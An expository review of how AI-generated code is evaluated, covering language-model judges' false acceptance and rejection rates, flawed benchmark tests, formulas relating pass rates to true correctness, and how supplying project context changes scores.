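Professional reviewers are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models as judges instead. In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) found 42 studies of such judges in software engineering, 27 of which dealt with generated code. In their definition, a judge receives the item to assess, the criteria and the type of evaluation (a verdict on one item, or a comparison of several). It may also receive a reference solution, but many judges work without one.

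Crupi and colleagues left the reference out because somebody reviewing new code in practice wouldn't have one. The eight judges were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, and three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama. They judged functions that the same eight models had written, along with the developers' own. The researchers then compared the verdicts with the results of CoderEval's tests. GPT-4-turbo did best:

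| | Correct functions it accepted | Wrong functions it accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Python | 46% | 35% | 0.10 |

These kappas measure agreement between a judge and the tests, whereas the outside developers' 0.69 measures agreement among people. The kappas still show that the judge performs poorly. If 40 of 100 Java functions were correct, GPT-4-turbo would accept about 29 of them and 30 of the 60 wrong ones, so a function it accepted would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. In Python, it rejected more than half of the correct code.

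To find out why the judges made mistakes, the researchers read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each model. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge missed a bug, such as the absence of a null check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, it failed to account for particular code from the project that the function needed. In another 27%, the description itself was ambiguous.

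Hallucination was the most common cause of false rejections, at 33%. The judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported that a feature was missing when it was there. In 19% of cases, it misread the code. Other judges rejected working code for reasons such as inefficiency. These percentages combine all eight models, including small ones whose verdicts were close to random, so the breakdown for GPT-4-turbo alone may differ.

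Missing context can't be the whole explanation, because Crupi and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis on the 80 Java and 58 Python functions without external dependencies.

### Developers' code and small changes

Crupi and colleagues also report that every judge underestimated code written by people. They subtracted the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) from the judge's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and averaged the differences. When GPT-4-turbo judged Java code, the average was −0.47 for the developers' code and between 0.19 and 0.41 for the models' code.

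Much of this contrast comes from the measure itself. The audit kept only tasks in which the developer's code passes its tests, so the test result for that code is always 1 and the difference can never be positive. The models' code often failed, which allows positive differences. It is fairer to compare only code that passed. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the developers' Java functions but 28% of all the passing Java functions, so it must have rejected fewer than 28% of the passing ones that models wrote. This may reflect a real bias, but the models probably succeeded on easier tasks, and easier code is easier to judge.

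In a further experiment, the researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT models had accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a planted fault and one with a change that leaves behaviour the same, such as a renamed variable. Both models rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the versions with harmless changes in Java and 36% in Python.

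Some of those reversals may not have been caused by the changes. The researchers chose functions that the judges had already accepted, and a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run would reject some of them on a second reading even if they were unchanged. Submitting the unchanged functions again would have shown how many rejections came from this variation alone.

### Newer judges and the correct code they reject

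Those eight judges are now old models. A newer study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), found a different weakness when it gave five models a written requirement and a short program. The models often rejected correct code, and asking them for an explanation and a proposed fix made this worse.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models, mostly small, fast versions such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. He also found serious problems with the labels marking which programs were correct. In one of the three benchmarks, the tests defined their assertions but never called them, so every program that loaded passed. The next table shows how often the judges rejected programs labelled correct.

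| Judges and labels | Asked for a verdict only | Asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five models in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| The same six, after stronger tests had corrected the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| The same six, after a further check against the written requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

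The drop between the first two rows reflects newer models, different settings and a different way of running them. The last two rows also include programs in Java. Most of the remaining drop comes from better labels. One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labelled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. The program still passed the stronger tests, and a model that rejected it was counted as wrong until Farrag compared the program with the requirement. He found 79 such defective programs among those that had passed. The last row may be somewhat too favourable, because he looked for defects mainly in programs that a judge had rejected.

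The current models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt, while GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions in CoderEval. The gap doesn't measure progress, because Farrag's programs were short and self-contained, and most of their bugs were planted. CoderEval's wrong functions were real attempts at code that often depends on a project the judge couldn't see.

Individual judges still varied widely in how often they rejected correct programs. On the labels corrected by stronger tests, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of correct programs when asked for a verdict only, and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9%. When asked to explain and fix, the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for Haiku. Farrag also cites a 2026 study in which twelve current models judged hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, but all but one missed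 at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

A judge that can run code may not test the program it is judging. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, execute code during its reviews. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 labelled correct (18%). It used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewrite of the program. Running the rewrite can show that the rewrite works, but not that the original had a fault.

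A high false rejection rate matters most when the majority of the code is correct. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, Farrag's best-checked rates imply that a judge asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix would reject about 10 buggy programs and 5 correct ones. About a third of its rejections would be mistaken, even though it rejects only 5.9% of correct programs.

### Judging patches to real projects

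*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tests recent language models as judges on SWE-bench Verified, where the code is closer to everyday work. Gemini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged patches for 250 issues. The patches came from 35 submissions based on the coding agent mini-SWE-agent. The models rejected a median of 9.6%, 13.1% and 22.2%, respectively, of the patches that had passed the tests. They also accepted many patches that had failed.

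On comparable tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. A strong agent's failed patch presumably looks more convincing, perhaps because it is nearly right. A researcher who measured a judge's error rate on last year's agents and applied it to this year's stronger ones would therefore overestimate how many of the new patches are correct.

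The rate at which the judges accepted failed patches also fell by 38 to 48 points as the share of other agents that solved the issue rose from none to all. Hard issues may be harder to judge, but an issue that no agent solves is also more likely to have an unfair test, like many of those in OpenAI's audit. Some of the "false" acceptances may therefore be correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected. Someone would have to read the disputed patches to find out, as Farrag did with his disputed programs.

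### Showing the judge the reference

A reference implementation could give a judge much of the information it lacks, because it shows which project code a function has to use and how the developer resolved an ambiguous description. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, unfamiliar project code and ambiguous descriptions accounted for more than half of the false acceptances.

It can also expose shallow fixes. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports that AI agents fixing Linux kernel crashes often stop a particular crash without correcting its cause. On patches for 79 bugs, its model judge agreed about 90% of the time with people who had compared the agents' patches with the developers'. This is a good result for recognising equivalence, but it can't show whether the judge penalises valid alternatives, because the people also used the developer's patch as their standard.

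Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *LMR-BENCH*. They deleted functions from the code behind 23 research papers to make 28 tasks, and had six AI systems rewrite the functions. They then gave a model judge each new function alongside the reference. Of the 168 new functions, 61 passed the tests, human graders rated 52 completely correct, and the judge rated only 31 completely correct. The judge and the human graders directly contradicted each other on 9.5% of the functions, and the humans had accepted the code in nearly all of those cases.

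Yan and colleagues conclude that the judge gave too much weight to similarity with the reference. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it because they never ran the judge without the reference. Farrag's judges also rejected correct code, though they had no reference. The human verdicts aren't a perfect standard, since the researchers say the human graders sometimes marked unfamiliar but plausible solutions as logically correct even when the output was wrong.

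A direct test would run the same judge on the same functions with and without the reference. Some of these functions should be correct but behave differently from the developer's where the description leaves the behavior open, such as the version of averageRating that returns NaN. If the reference makes the judge catch more bugs but also reject the NaN version, it reduces wrong acceptances but adds wrong rejections.

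The wording of the question probably matters too. A judge asked whether two functions are equivalent should reject the NaN version. A researcher could instead ask it to list the differences and then say, for each one, whether the description or the surrounding project requires the developer's behaviour. Yao and colleagues already split the work similarly, using a second agent to discard tests that go beyond the description.

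Evaluators could also give the judge test results. Farrag describes a 2026 experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six models reviewed a coding agent's patches. Five of them rejected fewer acceptable patches when given the official test results, and two then judged every patch correctly. This method depends on the quality of the tests, and an over-strict test like the one for SWE-bench's Pylint task would mislead the judge.

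## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to read a low pass rate

Whether code is judged correct depends on who or what judges it and on the information the model had when it generated the code. The table compares the main studies and benchmarks on these points.

| Case | What the model saw | Where the tests came from | Role of the reference | Final verdict | Errors measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
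| 100 Java methods | Comment, signature and the rest of the class | The projects | Standard of behaviour for the inspectors | Two inspectors | False acceptance |
| CoderEval | Signature and description | The projects, plus a researcher's additions | Had to pass the tests | Tests | Both, in part, in a later audit |
| RepoMasterEval | Code around the gap and similar code from other files | The projects, plus the researchers' additions | Source of the mutants | Tests | False acceptance, through mutants |
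| REPOCOD | Signature, docstring and whatever project code the system found | The projects | Used to find the relevant tests | Tests | Neither |
| RealClassEval | A class without the code inside its methods | Pynguin | Supplied the expected results | Tests | Neither |
| PolyCodeEval | Signature and a model-written description, with or without project code | The projects, plus Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Basis for the descriptions; had to pass the tests | Tests | Neither |
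| SWE-bench Verified | The issue and the whole project | The projects, including tests from the developer's pull request | Had to pass the tests | Tests | Both, in separate audits |
| METR's review | The issue and the whole project | Same as SWE-bench Verified | Merged patches served as a baseline | Maintainers | Both, judged by what maintainers would merge |

All these studies run the generated code and trust the developer's code at some point, but they differ in how much depends on that trust. RealClassEval's tests can require generated code to reproduce any quirk of the developer's code. PolyCodeEval has some of the same risk, because Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests for poorly covered projects and kept the tests that the original code passed. The added tests raised average line coverage from 79.7% to 93.9%. The model also wrote the task descriptions with the developer's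 code in view, so they are more likely than an ordinary docstring to mention what the tests check.

Researchers have looked for false acceptances much more often than for false rejections. False rejections are harder to establish because someone has to read the failing solution, understand the test it failed, and decide whether the test was fair.

### From a pass rate to a success rate

Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, r the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept. The observed pass rate q is then

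q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The first term counts correct solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong solutions that pass. Solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − r − a)

Suppose a benchmark reports a pass rate of 30%. The next table shows what could lie behind it, per 100 solutions.

| | a = 0.10, r = 0.20 | a = 0.02, r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and pass | 23 | 29 |
| Wrong and pass | 7 | 1 |
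| Correct and fail | 6 | 19 |
| Wrong and fail | 64 | 51 |
| True share correct (p) | 29% | 48% |

The tests in the right-hand column almost never accept wrong code, but they reject two correct solutions in five, perhaps because they require names that the task description doesn't give. The model's score is therefore much lower than the share of its solutions that are correct. In the left-hand column, the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions nearly cancel out, so the score is about right. A reader can't tell from a 30% pass rate alone which case applies.

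All three quantities also depend on what counts as correct. If the inspectors had judged Copilot's tolerations method by its Javadoc alone, they might have accepted it. That would have raised p and lowered a with no change to the code or the tests.

Audits usually report the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which is different from a, the share of wrong solutions that pass. Yao and colleagues rejected 7.6% of the 805 GPT-5.6-sol patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, or about 61. The pass rate was 80.5%, so about 195 other patches failed. If all of those were wrong, the tests accepted 61 of 256 wrong patches, and a is about 24%. A strong model produces few wrong patches, so the ones that pass can be a large share of them even when they are a small share of all passing patches.

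### Estimating the two error rates

Corso and colleagues' study of 100 Java methods gives an estimate of *a*. The inspectors judged 83 of the 400 suggestions correct. The other 317 included 41 that had passed the tests, so *a* is about 13%.

That figure is low in large part because the compiler rejected 135 of the 317 wrong suggestions before any test ran. Of the 182 that compiled, 23% passed the tests. The estimate also depends on how the inspectors settled their 19 disagreements. If they had settled all of them as "wrong", a would have been about 18%.

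The rate differed between assistants even though they faced the same tests:

| | Not judged correct | Of these, passed the tests | Estimate of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 68 | 15 | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 77 | 11 | 14% |
| Bard | 85 | 8 | 9% |
| Tabnine | 87 | 7 | 8% |

Copilot wrote the most correct methods, but its wrong methods also passed most often. The numbers are small, but the pattern is consistent with better assistants making subtler mistakes. A researcher therefore shouldn't measure how often one model's wrong methods pass and use that rate to correct another model's score.

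The study can't provide an estimate of r, because nobody read the 276 suggestions that failed to compile or failed a test. If x of them were correct, r would be x / (83 + x). Even if only one failure in ten had been correct, r would be 25%, and the four assistants' true success rate would be 28% instead of 21%. The estimate of a would also rise a little, because there would be fewer wrong suggestions to divide by.

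Running the reference implementation partially checks r, since it's one solution that should pass. It failed in 13% of CoderEval's tasks, and in 11% of DevEval's tasks in the environment used by *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*. All of PolyCodeEval's reference solutions pass, but its tests may still reject correct code written differently.

### Which methods are in the sample

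Copilot's score of 32 out of 100 would probably have been different with another 100 methods. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 42%. If researchers repeated the study many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

ChatGPT's score of 23 has an interval of about 16% to 32%, which overlaps with Copilot's. That doesn't mean the two were equally good. Because both assistants worked on the same methods, it is better to compare them only on the methods where one succeeded and the other failed, as Yang and colleagues do in PolyCodeEval.

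The interval for Copilot assumes that the methods are a random sample and that success on one is unrelated to success on another. Neither assumption quite holds, because Corso and colleagues deliberately picked methods of varied complexity, and some came from the same project. The interval also doesn't account for errors by the inspectors or the chance that Copilot would have suggested something else on a second try.

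The mix of methods matters as well. Copilot got 50% of the self-contained methods right, 50% of the class-dependent ones and 15% of the externally dependent ones. Externally dependent methods were much more common in the pool of 560 eligible methods than in the sample. Weighting Copilot's rates by how many of each kind were in the pool gives

(53 × 50% + 101 × 50% + 406 × 15.4%) / 560 ≈ 25%

The paper gives two inconsistent counts of the sampled methods in each class, but the estimate is about 25% with either. A rough 95% interval is 17% to 33%.

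Reweighting also reverses the order of the two weakest assistants. Bard leads Tabnine by 15 to 13 in the sample, but Tabnine leads by about 12% to 10% with the pool's weights. Both gaps are well within the range of chance, so neither order is good evidence that one assistant is better.

This calculation assumes that the sampled methods in each class resemble the eligible ones in that class. The sampled methods were probably more complex, because the researchers spread their choices across complexity levels while half of the pool had a complexity of 2 or less. If Copilot did better on simple methods, 25% is too low. The pool also isn't typical of Java code.

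A larger benchmark reduces the role of chance. With 2,324 functions, the usual formula gives a PolyCodeEval score a margin of error of about two percentage points. The real margin is wider because the functions come from just 58 projects, and functions from the same project tend to be similarly difficult.

### Supplying the missing project code

If models fail mainly because they lack access to the project, giving the same model more of it should raise its score. Several experiments from 2026 test this. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* introduces DyCoder, in which a language model follows calls from one function to the next and picks out the useful ones. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* introduces Hydra, which combines a model trained to recognise a function's dependencies with a search for similar code. The last column of the table shows how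 much the number of failures fell.

| Benchmark | Model | Without project code | With project code | Method | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval (Python) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.0% | 51.0% | DyCoder | 36% |
| DevEval | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.9% | 47.3% | DyCoder | 39% |
| DevEval | GPT-4.1 mini | 19.7% | 31.9% | Hydra | 15% |
| RepoExec | GPT-4.1 mini | 21.6% | 43.6% | Hydra | 28% |
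| PolyCodeEval | GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 71.7% | RepoCoder | 45% |

Missing context is a major cause of low scores, since supplying it doubled or tripled some of them. But more than half of the failures remained in every row. DyCoder removed 39% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on DevEval, or 45% if we leave out the 209 tasks whose reference solutions fail.

When GPT-5.4 was given no project code in PolyCodeEval, 63.5% of its functions compiled, and 77% of those passed all their tests. With RepoCoder, 85.4% compiled, and 84% of those passed. If only the compile rate had changed, the score would have risen to about 66%, so better compilation accounts for roughly three quarters of the gain.

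Something similar happens in Python, although Python programs usually fail later, when they run. On RepoExec, Hydra reduced errors caused by missing names, missing attributes and wrong types. AssertionErrors rose, presumably because more of the code ran far enough for a test to check its answer.

GPT-5.4, however, did no better on PolyCodeEval's 252 Python functions with RepoCoder (42.1%) than without it (42.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on the same functions, from 26.2% to 35.7%. It isn't clear why GPT-5.4 didn't, but a low score on those functions can't be explained simply by the lack of a project search.

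Poorly chosen context can even lower the pass rate. With GPT-4.1 mini on DevEval, RepoCoder reduced it from 19.7% to 17.5%. Nan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TICoder*, also found that RepoCoder did worse on DevEval than a simple search for similar functions. They suggest this is because RepoCoder cuts files into fixed stretches of text, which splits functions in the middle. If adding context doesn't help, the search may have returned the wrong code.

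*Rivet* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that the choice matters. It kept the model, the agent, the instructions and the amount of context the same, and changed only how a program selected and shortened the project code. With 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context, DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate on DevEval ranged from 30.9% with a summary written by a language model to 59.9% with the paper's own method, which follows imports, calls and settings from the most relevant files. The code immediately around the missing function gave 43.3%. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, Rivet scored 54.5% with 4,000 tokens, while the strongest rival methods scored 50.1% with 4,000 and 52.5% with 8,000.

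One task is a function in Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. The function loads a user's settings or falls back on the defaults. The project already has a helper, get_config(), that reads and combines settings, but the task description doesn't mention it. With Rivet's context, the model called the helper and returned a copy of the defaults. With weaker context, it sometimes wrote its own code to read the file, or returned the original defaults, which a caller could change by accident. A model can't work out these conventions from the description, however good it is at programming.

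The two papers' results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on DevEval range from 13.9% to 59.9%. The experiments at these extremes differed in more than the context they gave the model. In the DyCoder experiments, the function's signature was the only task description, while in *Rivet* the model worked inside an agent and had a written requirement. The range still shows why a benchmark score shouldn't be quoted with only the model's name.

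Tests can also act as context. TICoder, Nan and colleagues' system, uses test cases while it plans and writes the code. With GPT-4o mini, it passed 31.0% of DevEval's tasks, compared with 25.3% for the best competing system. Removing the test cases from the final writing step lowered the score to 27.8%, so the tests in that step accounted for more than half of TICoder's lead.

### The latest scores

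These are among the highest scores in the 2026 papers on writing single functions:

| Benchmark | System | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyCodeEval | GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder | 71.7% |
| PolyCodeEval | DeepSeek-V4 Pro with RepoCoder | 65.9% |
| PolyCodeEval | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with AlignCoder | 59.4% |
| DevEval | GPT-5 mini with Rivet | 66.3% |
| DevEval | GPT-5 with a standard agent | 58.9% |
| RepoExec | GPT-5 mini with Rivet | 53.5% |
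| RepoExec | GPT-5 with a standard agent | 47.3% |
| CoderEval (Python) | DeepSeek-V3 with TICoder, which sees test cases | 56.1% |
| CoderEval (Java) | DeepSeek-V3 with TICoder, which sees test cases | 55.7% |

Several of these models already have successors, so the table doesn't show the limit of what AI can do. The scores on the older benchmarks (CoderEval from 2023, DevEval and RepoExec from 2024) may also be too high because of contamination.

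GPT-5 mini with well-chosen context scored higher than the larger GPT-5 on both benchmarks, and on DevEval it cost about a quarter as much. Ranking the two models by these scores would be a mistake because they were given different context.

Coding agents have also done well on larger pieces of code. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, fill in 150 whole files. It completed 76.7% of them correctly, compared with 55.3% when GPT-5.4 had only the prompt. But Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did no better than the same model with only the prompt (56.7% and 57.3%). It crashed or hit the ten-minute limit in 20 tasks, and those failures reflect the setup more than the model's ability to write correct code.

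Building a complete project is much harder. The best agent in PolyCodeEval produced a fully working one in 31.0% of cases, even with the file structure and interfaces supplied. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a best average test pass rate of 19.39% for older models writing whole projects from a design. These figures shouldn't be compared with scores for single functions.

### One issue in 27 and 59.4% of tasks

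METR's figure of 1 issue in 27 and OpenAI's figure of 59.4% of tasks measure different things, so they are not conflicting estimates of false rejection on SWE-bench Verified.

| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Issues from three projects, with AI-written patches that had failed | Tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts |
| What people judged | Patches | Tests and task descriptions |
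| Question | Would you merge this patch? | Could a solver reasonably pass this task as described? |
| Result | 1 of 27 issues (3.7%) | 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%) |

r is the share of acceptable solutions that failed the tests, which neither figure measures. METR's figure is the share of failures that were acceptable. We can convert it to r if we assume that the 27 issues are typical of all the failures. The models failed the tests on about 42% of tasks, and 3.7% of those failures would be acceptable, which is 1.6% of all tasks. The maintainers would have merged passing patches on about another 23% of tasks. By the maintainers' standard, r is then 1.6 / (1.6 + 23), or about 6%. If 19% of failures were actually acceptable, which METR's result allows, r would be about 26%.

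A rough calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose that 59 of 100 failed patches belong to flawed tasks, as in OpenAI's sample. If half of those 59 work properly, and maintainers would merge 40% of the working ones (about the share of passing patches that METR's maintainers accepted), they would merge about 12 of the 100. The halving is only a guess, but 12% is within the range that METR's small sample allows. The results are easier still to reconcile after allowing for OpenAI's choice of tasks on which a strong model had struggled.

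Wu and colleagues cite a check of all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, not only failed ones. The developers of Agentless, a program repair system, did the check and found that 10.0% of the issues lacked necessary information, such as a required name or exact wording. This figure counts only gaps in the descriptions, not every kind of unfair test.

To measure r directly, researchers would need several correct solutions to each of a random set of tasks, written independently of the reference and checked by people who know the project. They could then run the tests and count how many solutions fail. This takes a lot of work, which helps explain why estimates of r are scarce.

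### Diagnosing a score of 30%

Suppose a model is given only the signatures and Javadoc comments of 1,000 Java methods from real projects and has to write the methods. Of its attempts, 300 pass, 400 are invalid and 300 are incorrect. The numbers in this example are invented, but the checks are ones the studies have used or could have used.

The researcher starts with the compile failures because the compiler's messages are easy to sort. Suppose 280 of the 400 involve a class or method that the prompt didn't show, 40 lack only an import, and 80 are other mistakes. The researcher reruns the same model with relevant project code in the prompt, and the score rises to 45%. Both scores are worth reporting because they measure the model under different conditions. For Python, the researcher would instead sort the run-time errors and count those involving missing names or attributes.

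The next check is on the tests themselves. The developer's code fails in 60 tasks, and an empty body or a dummy return passes in another 40. The researcher drops all 100 tasks. In the original run, the model had passed none of the 60 and 30 of the 40, which leaves the following results:

| | All tasks | After removing faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 300 | 270 |
| Invalid | 400 | 360 |
| Incorrect | 300 | 270 |
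| Total | 1,000 | 900 |
| Pass rate | 30% | 30% |

The score hasn't changed, but only because the two faults happened to cancel out. A different model could have gained or lost several points.

Then the researcher draws 200 of the remaining tasks at random and compares each description with its tests, without knowing whether the model passed. In 40 tasks, the tests require something that neither the description nor the code in the prompt reveals. The model passed 4 of these 40 (10%) and 56 of the other 160 (35%). This difference suggests that incomplete descriptions lower the score, although those tasks may also be harder in other ways. Looking only at failed tasks would have made incomplete descriptions seem more common than they are.

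Two people read a random 100 of the 270 methods marked incorrect and judge them by the requirement, not by their resemblance to the developer's code. They find 20 that are right, which suggests about 54 false rejections among the 270. They also read a random 100 of the 270 methods that passed and find 10 that are wrong, which suggests about 27 false acceptances.

The model therefore wrote about 297 correct methods out of 900, of which 243 passed and 54 failed. If we assume all the invalid methods were wrong, p is 33%, a is 4.5% and r is 18%. Because the readers saw only samples, p could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 36%, before allowing for the choice of tasks. In this example, grading errors account for about three percentage points and the missing project code for 15.

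The readers may be unable to decide whether some methods are right, as happened in the audit by Wang and colleagues. The researcher can then calculate p twice, counting all the undecided methods first as right and then as wrong, and publish both results.
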